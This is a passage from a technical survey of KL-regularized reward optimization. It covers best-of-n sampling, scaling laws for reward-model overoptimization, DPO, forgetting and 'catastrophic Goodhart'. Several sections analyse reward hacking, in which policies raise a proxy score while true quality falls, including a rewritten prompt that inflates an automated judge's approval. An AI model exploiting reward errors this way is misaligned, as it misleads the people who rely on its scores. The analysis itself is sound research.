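d_n(ε) = (1 − ε)ⁿ · [ log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n ] + [ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ] · log( [ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ]/ε )

This is the exact divergence when the best response has probability ε and every other response is vanishingly rare. With ε set to the probability of the true best response, d_n is a proven upper bound on the divergence. In practice nobody knows which response is best, so the estimator sets ε to the probability of the response that best-of-n returned and averages over many runs. The estimate never exceeds the old formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average never falls below the true divergence, and this held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests. In the three-response example, the estimator averages 0.17 at n = 2, above the true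 0.097, but at n = 100 it agrees with the true value of 2.95.

The estimate can be noisy when a few rare responses are much better than the rest. In one constructed case, the three best responses have probabilities of 10⁻⁵, 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹. As n grows, the divergence levels off after best-of-n has sampled one of them, then rises again when n is large enough to sample the next, at about 1,000 and 100,000 draws. Near those values of n, estimates vary widely between runs.

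The value n/(n + 1) is likewise only an upper bound on the win rate, because draws and fresh samples can tie and a tie counts as half a win. The win rate falls short of this bound by at most (n − 1)δ/2, and the shortfall approaches a limit of at least ε/2 as n grows. With two equally likely outcomes, the win rate therefore never exceeds 75%.

Because the formula overestimates the KL divergence, studies that used it to compare methods made best-of-n look further from the reference than it was. Stiennon and colleagues found that at equal average reward, their PPO policies were further from the reference than best-of-n, and labelers judged the two about equally good. Correcting the overestimate can only widen the difference in KL. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) lists the formula as an upper bound in its table of known bounds.

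### Best-of-n as an optimal policy for a different reward

Writing Fⁿ⁻¹ as an exponential turns the distribution of best-of-n into a tilted reference:

π_n(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( (n − 1) · log F(y) )

This is the formula for π*, with log F(y) as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). Best-of-n therefore exactly solves a KL-regularized problem in which the reward is the logarithm of a response's rank instead of its score. Best-of-2 corresponds to β = 1 and best-of-101 to β = 0.01. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi et al., 2025) derives this result and adds a correction for responses that are not rare.

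A response at the first percentile has a reward of −4.6, a median response −0.69 and the best response 0, so the logarithm penalizes bad responses more than it rewards good ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this property, together with the fact that only the ranking of scores matters, makes best-of-n more robust to reward hacking. Ranking does prevent one extremely high score from dominating, but best-of-n still selects a bad response if the reward model ranks it first.

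The rank-based reward shows that best-of-n and π* are the same policy when the score r is a straight-line function of log F, because π* doesn't change if a constant is added to the reward, or if the reward and β are multiplied by the same factor. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that this is the only case for rewards that vary continuously. In this case there is a highest reward b, and the shortfall b − r of a random response follows an exponential distribution, so most responses score close to b and a few score far below it. If the average shortfall is c, best-of-n equals π* at β = c/(n − 1) for every n.

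Best-of-n also matches π* exactly when the reward is 1 or 0 and ties are broken at random. Both raise the chance of a correct answer and keep the proportions among the correct answers. In the example with a 20% success rate, best-of-8 multiplies the odds of success by 20, which matches π* at β = 0.33. On a prompt that the reference solves once in a thousand attempts, it multiplies them by 8, which matches β = 0.48. Best-of-n is thus optimal on each prompt separately, but the matching β differs from prompt to prompt.

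### How far best-of-n falls below the frontier

For other reward distributions, best-of-n falls short of the reward-KL frontier by an amount that depends on the distribution's upper tail. The table assumes that the rewards of reference samples are normally distributed and compares the average gain of best-of-n with the highest gain possible at the same divergence, √(2 · KL), both in standard deviations.

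| n | Gain of best-of-n | Highest possible gain at the same KL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| 60,000 | 4.27 | 4.47 |

Best-of-n gets between 91% and 96% of the gain possible at the same KL. At n = 100, it reaches a gain of 2.51 with a KL of 3.62 nats, while π* reaches the same gain with 3.14 nats. This small difference is why Monteiro Paes and colleagues found best-of-n on or close to their estimated frontier.

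Heavier tails widen the gap between best-of-n and π*. If rewards have an exponential upper tail with a standard deviation of 1, best-of-100 gains 4.19, and π* gains 5.49 at the same divergence. An outstanding response can then score far above the good ones, but best-of-n uses only the ranks of the rewards, so it can't put extra weight on that response. The same happens in the three-response example, where the best response scores 3 and the next best 1. Best-of-2 has an expected reward of 0.705, while π* reaches 0.772 at the same 0.097 nats.

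Measured by win rate, best-of-n is even closer to optimal. A policy's win rate is its average value of F, so the best policy tilts the reference by exp(F/β). *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) treats both policies as reweightings of the reference by reward rank, using an exponential function for the optimum and a power function for best-of-n. Its formulas for win rate and KL assume that each response has negligible probability, and they don't depend on the prompt. Best-of-2 has a win rate of 66.7%, while the highest possible at the same KL is 67.6%. At n = 4 the figures are 80.0% and 80.4%, and at n = 100 they agree to six decimal places.

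Beirami and colleagues plotted both families of policies for a model with three outcomes of probability 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. At each divergence, the two families had very similar win rates but could assign very different probabilities to the outcomes.

### Proofs for long responses

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that best-of-n approaches π* as responses get longer. The proof assumes that the model draws every token independently from the same distribution and that the reward is a sum of one score per token. For a response of m tokens, it compares the optimal policy at a divergence of mδ nats with best-of-n at n = exp(mδ), because this choice of n guarantees that best-of-n has a divergence of at most mδ nats.

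The proof first shows that each token's share of the winning response converges to its share under π*, so the two policies earn the same reward per token in the limit. It then uses the lemma that a policy's KL divergence from π* is at most e/β if the policy diverges from the reference no more than π* does and its expected reward is within e of π*'s. The lemma follows from the identity that proved the closed form, since such a policy's J is at most e below the maximum. Yang and colleagues conclude that KL(π_n ‖ π*)/m goes to zero.

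Because the theorem divides the divergence between the two policies by m, it shows only that the total divergence grows more slowly than the length, not that it goes to zero. The policies still differ in the example of 100 independent choices between A and B, where at β = 1, π* averages 73.1 A's at 11.1 nats and best-of-n with the matching n of about 66,000 averages 71.1. The match per token improves with length, but the required number of draws also grows. With 1,000 choices, the theorem requires about 10⁴⁸ draws, so no one can approach the limit in practice.

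Yang and colleagues also ran small-scale tests on random distributions, comparing best-of-n for n up to 1,000 with the optimal policy at the same KL divergence from the reference policy. The KL divergence between the two policies was always below 0.01 nats with more than 1,000 possible outcomes, and below 0.5 nats with fewer than 10. Their choice of reward, the logarithm of a random probability, may have made the policies more similar. If those probabilities came from rescaling uniform random numbers, the shortfall from the highest reward is close to exponentially distributed, and the two policies are equal when it is exactly exponential.

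Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the theorem to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, and to rewards that add up over neighboring stretches of text. This is more realistic than assuming independent tokens, but the limit still requires responses that are very long compared with the model's memory, and a language model can usually see everything it has written. A reward for a correct final answer also doesn't add up over stretches of text. For single-token responses, Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that the divergence between the two policies shrinks as 1/d² when the reference is uniform over d outcomes and the reward is the logarithm of the rank. With 100 outcomes and n = 10, the divergence is about 0.00002 nats.

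### The cost in draws

The frontier shows the highest reward at a given KL divergence, but the computation best-of-n needs depends on the number of draws, and other methods can get more reward from the same number. One is what Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat, which keeps sampling until a response reaches a set score. If a fraction w of reference samples reach it, the divergence is log(1/w), the win rate is 1 − w/2, and the average number of draws is 1/w. At the 3.62 nats of best-of-100, its win rate is 98.7%, slightly below 99.0%, but it needs only 37 draws on average. Beirami and colleagues conclude that best-of-n gives the better trade-off between win rate and divergence, and that rewind-and-repeat raises the reward more for a given amount of computation.

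Best-of-n also doesn't use the rewards of earlier responses to improve later ones. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does. It adds random noise to the internal vector from which the model computes its next-token probabilities, generates a batch of responses, moves the average of the noise toward the noise that produced high rewards, and repeats. In the paper's experiments, this raised the reward more than best-of-n did with the same number of generated responses. The method requires access to the model's internals, while best-of-n needs only its outputs.

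### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

A model trained to reproduce π_n would give the benefit of n draws from a single draw. The simplest method is to fine-tune on best-of-n winners, as Meta did with Llama 2 according to Beirami and colleagues. This minimizes KL(π_n ‖ π). *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) minimizes the opposite divergence, KL(π ‖ π_n), using the formula for π_n. By the identity behind the closed-form optimal policy, this is KL-regularized reinforcement learning with log F as the reward.

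BOND (best-of-n distillation) minimizes a weighted average of KL(π_n ‖ π) and KL(π ‖ π_n). Sessa and colleagues estimate F(y) as the fraction of a few other responses sampled from the reference that score no higher than y. They tested this on news summarization with a small model, using 16 samples per prompt and n of 4, 8 and 16. Weighting the two divergences equally brought the model close to best-of-n in both directions. Training only on KL(π_n ‖ π) produced lower-ranked responses than the other settings.

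Large values of n are hard to imitate directly. Sixteen samples are too few to reliably distinguish a response in the top 1% from one in the top 5%, and raising the estimate of F to the power n − 1 magnifies the error. Sessa and colleagues avoid this by repeatedly imitating best-of-2, starting each round from the last model. The best of two best-of-2 winners is the best of four draws, so M rounds amount to best-of-2ᴹ. Ten perfect rounds would give best-of-1,024, which is 5.93 nats from the original reference, although each round moves only 0.19 nats. In their tests, training toward a fixed n stopped improving, while the repeated version kept raising the reward and stayed on the same reward-KL curve. The repeated method therefore has no built-in stopping point.

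Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, train for the opposite situation, in which the user will still draw many responses and keep the best. They first trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a coding model, with ordinary GRPO, using the fraction of tests a program passed as the reward. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, the chance that a single attempt passed every test rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but the chance that at least one of 128 attempts did so fell from 54.1% to 51.6%.

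The optimal policy π* would never show this decline. A program that passes every test earns the highest reward, so π* raises the probability of such programs on every problem at every β, and success in 128 attempts can only increase. The decline must therefore come from the training process. One likely contributor is that GRPO, as Bagirov and colleagues write it, penalizes divergence from the previous policy rather than a fixed reference.

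Their remedy is to maximize the expected reward of the best of k responses. They draw a batch for each problem and credit every response with the highest reward in each subset of size k that contains it. With k = 2 and three responses that score 0, 0.5 and 1, the credits are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.67. The middle response earns no more than the worst one because the top response beats both, so training does not push the model toward mediocre programs. Bagirov and colleagues report that this raises the average best reward among k attempts by up to 3.7 percentage points over the other methods they tried.

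## KL divergence as a measure of optimization pressure

Raising a policy's expected reward makes some responses more common and others rarer. Optimization pressure is the strength of that selection, and researchers often measure it by the new policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. A policy that keeps only the top 1/n of the reference policy's responses has a KL divergence of log n nats. One nat corresponds to keeping the best 37% of responses, 5 nats to the best 0.7%, and 10 nats to the best one in 22,000.

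Best-of-n sampling makes this scale concrete and requires no training. Solving its KL formula for n shows that, for K above roughly 3, a divergence of K nats corresponds to choosing the best of about exp(K + 1) draws. A trained policy 6 nats from the reference is therefore as selective as best-of-1,100. The same scale applies to other selection rules. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyzes best-of-Poisson, which randomizes the number of draws, and finds numerically that its KL divergence is at most about 0.007 nats higher than that of the optimal tilted policy for the same reward.

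Experiments suggest that two policies at the same KL divergence from the reference policy exploit errors in the reward model to about the same extent if they come from the same method, but not if they come from different methods. KL divergence therefore does not seem to measure optimization pressure consistently across methods.

### A gold reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking quality during optimization takes far more preference judgments than people could affordably supply, so they replaced human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, called the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They held out a tenth of these comparisons and used the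 rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, usually with no KL penalty. They shifted all scores so that the initial policy averaged zero and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold score of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the initial policy's average.

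With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of KL(π ‖ π_ref), they found that two formulas fit the gold score R:

Best-of-n: R = d · (a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b, which Gao and colleagues call α and β, differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The term a·d has the form of the square-root law, and the other term is a loss that grows faster than d.

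Setting the derivative to zero gives each curve's peak. For best-of-n, the derivative is a − 2b·d, so the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) with a height of a²/(4b). It returns to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the derivative is a − b·log d − b, so the gold score peaks at log d = a/b − 1 with a height of b·d. It returns to zero at log d = a/b, where the KL divergence is e² ≈ 7.4 times its value at the peak.

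The table uses a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n, and a = 0.4 and b = 0.12 for reinforcement learning. These are invented values, chosen to give the two curves nearly the same height.

| KL from the reference (nats) | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 6.25 | 1.25 (peak) | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 106 | out of reach | 1.24 (peak) |
| 400 | out of reach | 0.81 |

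Best-of-n would need about 10⁴⁶ draws to reach 106 nats.

### How well the curves predict

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats. The formula then fit new data well up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen. The reinforcement learning formula also extrapolated well from low to high divergences, but they had chosen its form after seeing the high-divergence data.

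That formula must fail near d = 0, because its slope becomes infinite there while the frontier's slope is finite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixed the slope but extrapolated much worse. The best fits using a power of d had exponents so close to zero that the curve was nearly logarithmic anyway.

The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. For reinforcement learning, a single value of a fit every size, while b fell as the proxy grew. Larger proxies therefore gave later and higher peaks, which a trainer could predict from a few small runs.

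The amount of preference data had a less regular effect. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance, and training on the same data repeatedly did not help. Validation loss at chance is ln 2 ≈ 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655.

Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a better gold score and gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, but both reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

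These curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy chose "A sponge" at n = 10, with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it chose an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it chose an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

### What the two coefficients represent

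Random error in the proxy can explain a lower slope but not the eventual fall. Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with variance 1. The optimal policy for this proxy gains equal amounts of gold reward and noise, so half of its apparent improvement is real. Its gold score is d (a = 1, b = 0), compared with √2 · d for a perfect proxy. Both scores keep rising as d grows.

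Gao and colleagues therefore interpret the coefficient a as reflecting this kind of loss, which they call regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They attribute the coefficient b mostly to the proxy's failures on responses unlike its training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, but the proxy still rewards extra length beyond the point where it helps.

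Their formula also estimates the effect of retraining the proxy. Suppose the trainer collects fresh comparisons and retrains the proxy k times, moving the policy by d/k in each round. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances d/k add up, the final gold score is d · (a − b·log d + b·log k). Retraining adds b·d·log k to the score and reduces only the loss from the b term. The gain can't keep growing with k, because the formula breaks down for very small steps.

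### Why the two methods need different amounts of KL

In the experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to overoptimize. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, so its divergence grows only as log n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the previous policy, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. They conclude that trends in KL are consistent within one method, but that KL "should not be used to compare the amount of optimization" between methods.

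The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of against KL. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the proxy and gold scores but peaked at a higher gold score. The proxy score is a natural alternative to KL because both methods raise it directly, but it is comparable only between runs that use the same proxy.

In runs with several KL penalty coefficients, the gold score depended only on the divergence the policy had reached. A larger penalty made training level off at a smaller divergence, which had much the same effect as stopping early. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, as the theorem about π* predicts, but the gold score stayed the same, so the gap between the two grew.

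Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, for which they mostly used PPO's defaults. PPO's own limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they do not know why.

Coste and colleagues reproduced the main trends with open models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. With best-of-n sampling, they saw clear overoptimization only after mislabeling a quarter of the comparisons, probably because even 12,500 samples per prompt reach a KL divergence of only 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring that many answers for each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on a high-end GPU. Their PPO runs reached much larger KL divergences, and they cut off most plots at 150 nats.

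Part of that difference comes from measurement. For best-of-n they used the standard formula, while for PPO they averaged half the squared log-ratio, which is Schulman's estimator k₂. If the log-ratio of a whole response is normally distributed, this estimator gives KL + KL²/2 instead of KL, so a reading of 150 would correspond to a true divergence of about 16 nats. Applying the estimator to each token and summing the results would cause a much smaller error. KL values plotted under the same label can therefore be quite different quantities.

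They also found that a reward model's validation loss did not predict whether it would resist overoptimization. The model with the highest loss showed no overoptimization, while some with lower losses did. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, had found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation losses resist optimization equally well.

### Large changes that earn nothing and small changes that matter

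KL divergence counts every change in the probabilities of responses, whether or not the change affects the reward. Suppose a response contains 200 places where the reference policy chooses evenly between two synonyms, and the trained policy chooses one of them 75% of the time. Each place adds 0.13 nats, for a total of 26 nats. Best-of-n sampling would need roughly 650 billion draws to reach the same KL divergence, yet the synonym changes make the answers no better or worse. Training by gradient descent can cause many such changes as side effects, whereas best-of-n changes a word's frequency only to the extent that the word correlates with the score.

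Conversely, an important change in behavior can produce very little KL divergence. Suppose the reference policy produces a dangerous response once in a million samples, and the new policy produces it once in a hundred. If the other responses keep their relative proportions, the divergence is 0.01 × ln(10,000) + 0.99 × ln(0.99) ≈ 0.08 nats. Best-of-2 sampling has a divergence of up to 0.19 nats but can at most double the frequency of that response, to two in a million.

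Averaging over prompts hides such changes further. If the policy always gives a response that the reference policy gives one time in a million, but does so on only one prompt in a thousand and matches the reference on the rest, the divergence is 13.8 nats on each affected prompt and 0.014 nats on average.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the same point about reward hacking in general. It compares training a model's weights, selecting among its outputs and rewriting its prompt, and argues that distance from the starting policy can't rank these methods by their vulnerability to reward hacking. Vulnerability depends on whether the method can reach the responses that the evaluator overrates. In the three-response example, suppose the proxy gives the worthless first response the highest score. The reference already gives that response 70% of the time, so a policy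 that always gives it is only 0.36 nats away, but gold reward falls from 0.40 to 0.

Wahi's arguments are mathematical, with a small numerical illustration and no new experiments on language models. He cites an earlier case of his own in which rewriting a prompt raised an automated judge's approval rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in finding defects did not change. Limiting the length of prompt edits might not have prevented this, since a one-line instruction can change behavior substantially.

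### Direct Preference Optimization and related methods

DPO has no separate proxy whose score could rise while quality falls, but its results follow a similar curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, which stops widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses once it reaches a fixed margin. They tried seven penalty coefficients for each method and measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

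The win rate rose and then fell as the divergence from the reference increased. With the weaker penalties, it peaked after a quarter of one pass over the data, then declined as the divergence kept growing. IPO was less prone to this decline and stayed closer to the reference at the same coefficient, as its finite target for each comparison would suggest.

The reinforcement learning formula fit the win rates with half the error of a quadratic function of KL. The best-of-n formula, which is quadratic in d, fit about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The results therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall as KL increases, but they don't show which of the two formulas describes DPO.

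Unlike in the earlier study, policy size mattered a great deal. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference and began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO barely overoptimized. A likely reason is that a DPO policy also serves as its own reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models are harder to overoptimize.

Part of the decline involves response length. In held-out tests, length explained more of the implicit reward in small models and in models with strong penalties. But correcting for length did not stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse. Rafailov and colleagues also found that, among models of the same size, how accurately the implicit reward ranked pairs of responses did not predict the win rate.

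### How far the preference data can take a policy

The 2022 study left open how the best divergence depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an answer from a simplified model. Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses suit any given prompt. After M comparisons, the gain of a policy at most K nats from the reference satisfies

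gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The limit from K is the square-root bound on the frontier. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about any others. A policy can do no better than pick the best of the compared responses that suit the prompt, and the highest of N normal values is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

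The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling that number justifies only about 0.7 more nats. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations when p = 1.

They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each amount of data, they found the value of n, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n had the highest gold score. With the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The difference between √(log M) and log M was not significant for this proxy, but √(log M) fit significantly better for the two larger proxies trained without label noise. Reweighting the same 8,192 samples to approximate π* gave similar results.

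The theory treats responses as unrelated, so a comparison gives no information about similar responses, whereas real reward models generalize. The bound caps the gold score but does not predict that it will fall. The experiments also did not train any policies. Best-of-8,192 is only 8.0 nats from the reference, and reweighting 8,192 samples can't exceed 9.0 nats, so the results don't show whether the rule holds at the divergences that PPO reaches.

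### Newer kinds of reward

Two studies from 2026 found the same rise and fall when the rewards came from language models that judge text by generating a verdict. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories, using DPO on fresh pairs of stories that a judge model compared during training. Some judges reasoned before choosing, and others only gave an answer. A separate 32-billion-parameter model supplied the gold ratings, in Elo points.

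The policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached a peak gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. By then, a policy that used the same judge without any judge training had a rating of 542. Reasoning judges agreed with the gold model on existing stories more often than answer-only judges did, but policies trained with answer-only judges reached higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons.

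The gold model might favor the answer-only judges because it is also an answer-only model trained in the same way. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference. The result still supports the finding from DPO that accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is a poor predictor of how well a reward works under optimization.

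*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar decline when the reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria that a response should meet. In a medical task, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score rose to 72%. In a science task, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. These results confirm that overoptimization occurs with newer rewards. But like the reasoning judge's ratings, they are measured against training steps rather than KL divergence, so they can't be used to test whether the formulas from 2022 still apply.

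### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when training on a new task makes a model worse at older ones. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that KL divergence predicts forgetting across training methods. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on math, science questions or tool use, either by imitating examples or by GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and no KL penalty. At the same performance on the new task, the GRPO models had declined much less on unrelated benchmarks.

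Forgetting under both methods followed nearly the same curve when plotted against the KL divergence from the original model on the new task's prompts. A quadratic function of the KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting for the language models. In a toy experiment with a small image classifier, it explained 96%, while several measures of how much the weights had changed explained 34% to 58%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the field, cites the 96% figure (as 0.96) in its summary of the finding, but that figure comes from the image classifier.

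This work uses KL(π_ref ‖ π), with the original model first, which is the reverse of the penalty's KL(π ‖ π_ref). The penalty's direction did nearly as well in the toy experiment, at 93%.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, when rewards are 0 or 1 and the policies the model can represent meet some conditions, policy gradients converge to the always-successful policy closest to the original, as measured by KL(π ‖ π_ref). If the model can represent every policy, this policy is the limit of π* as β approaches zero.

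Two experiments suggest that forgetting depends on the KL divergence between the original and trained models rather than on the training method. An image classifier trained by imitation, on labels chosen to minimize the divergence, forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. A model trained to imitate the outputs of a GRPO-trained model retained as much as that model did.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports smaller divergences and less forgetting with GRPO than with imitation, but it found a weaker relationship between the two. Across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. It estimated KL from just 100 examples, so noise may partly explain the weaker relationship.

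KL can be a better measure for comparing methods on forgetting than on overoptimization, because forgetting depends on all the changes to a model. A change in style that adds 26 nats of KL and no reward does not help optimize the reward, but it can still disturb what the model has learned.

### Reading a plot of reward against KL

Curves are directly comparable if they come from the same training method, with the same reference policy, prompts and way of measuring KL. For example, a gold score that peaks higher and at a larger KL divergence shows a more robust reward model. The divergence at the peak is also a sensible place to stop similar runs.

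When two methods optimize the same reward and their curves plot that reward against KL, the lower curve at a given KL is below the frontier, since the other method achieved more reward at the same divergence. The gap measures inefficiency, but the less efficient method may still produce the better model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning gained less per nat than best-of-n but reached a higher gold score.

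On a plot of gold reward against KL, the heights of the peaks can be compared across methods, but the KL values where they occur cannot. With the invented coefficients in the table above, best-of-n peaks at 6.25 nats. A trainer who stopped a PPO run at that KL would get a gold score of 0.73, when the run could have reached 1.24.

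## When the KL penalty does not prevent reward hacking

The KL penalty provably limits the damage from a wrong reward when the reward's errors are small compared with β, but it gives much weaker protection when the errors are large or when the reference policy gives some probability to bad behavior.

### A guarantee for bounded errors

Suppose a proxy reward is within e of the gold reward on every response. Let π* be the optimal policy for the gold reward and π̂ the optimal policy for the proxy, both at the same β. Then J(π̂) is at most e²/(2β) below J(π*), where J uses the gold reward.

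Since J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*), the shortfall is β · KL(π̂ ‖ π*), so we only need to bound this divergence. The policy π̂ is π* multiplied by exp(error/β) and renormalized. We can introduce the error gradually by multiplying π* by exp(s · error/β) and renormalizing as s rises from 0 to 1. The divergence from π* then grows at a rate of s times the variance of error/β. An error between −e and e has a variance of at most e², so the rate is at most s · e²/β². Integrating over s gives a divergence of at most e²/(2β²), so the shortfall is at most e²/(2β).

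In the three-response example, suppose the proxy scores the responses 0.5, 0.5 and 3 instead of 0, 1 and 3, so e is 0.5. At β = 1 the bound is 0.125, and the actual shortfall is 0.069. The expected gold reward of π̂ is also at most e²/(2β) below the reference policy's average, because J never exceeds the expected gold reward and the highest J is at least the reference's average.

Even without this argument, one can show that optimizing the proxy loses at most 2e, so the new bound is an improvement only when e is less than 4β. The new bound also depends on e, the largest error on any response, including gibberish. A reward model that is accurate to 0.1 on ordinary text but wrong by 10 on some strange string has an e of 10.

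The identity extends to multi-step tasks, including those in stochastic environments. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) shows that the shortfall is then β times the expected sum of the divergences from the optimal policy at each step.

As in the earlier bound for DPO, the shortfall depends on the square of the error, so it shrinks as 1/n with n labeled examples. The penalty therefore reduces the data a learner needs. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proves that coming within a small ε of the highest J takes on the order of 1/(βε) examples, compared with 1/ε² without the penalty. At β = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 100 examples instead of 10,000, ignoring factors common to both counts. The advantage disappears once β is as small as ε.

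The analysis assumes bounded rewards and a reference policy with good coverage. Good coverage means that if two reward functions assign nearly the same rewards to the reference policy's samples, they can't differ much on any response. This assumption excludes reward errors that appear only on responses the reference policy almost never produces.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study proxies whose errors have no upper limit. They write the proxy as the gold reward plus an error and ask how quickly large values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed, like a power law, if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than exp(−at) for every positive a. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like a normal distribution.

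Suppose the proxy reward of a reference sample exceeds t with probability t⁻², for t of at least 1. Responses above a million then occur once in a trillion samples. A policy that gives them 0.1% of its probability, and keeps everything else in proportion, has a KL divergence of 0.001 × ln(10⁹) + 0.999 × ln(0.999) ≈ 0.02 nats. Its expected reward rises by at least about 1,000. Higher thresholds give more reward for less KL:

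| Threshold | Reference probability above it | New probability above it | KL from the reference (nats) | Reward added, at least about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻³ | 0.02 | 1,000 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.003 | 10,000 |
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.0003 | 100,000 |

If the rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the mean reward by 1,000 would require a KL divergence of 500,000 nats. If they were exponentially distributed with the same standard deviation, it would require about 993 nats.

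For a heavy-tailed reward, the average of exp(r/β) that defines Z is infinite at every β, so J has no maximum and no optimal policy exists. Even at β = 1,000,000, the policy with a threshold of 10⁸ raises expected reward by at least 10,000, while its KL penalty is about 2,700.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this happens for every heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean. For any target expected reward and any positive KL limit, some policy reaches the target within the limit. They extend the result to language models, using the fact that each token determines the next state and the reward depends only on the finished text. For light-tailed rewards, a limit on KL also limits the expected reward, and the possible gain goes to zero as the KL limit does. So if the gold reward is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, some policies have a very high proxy reward, a KL near zero and a gold reward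 no better than the reference's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

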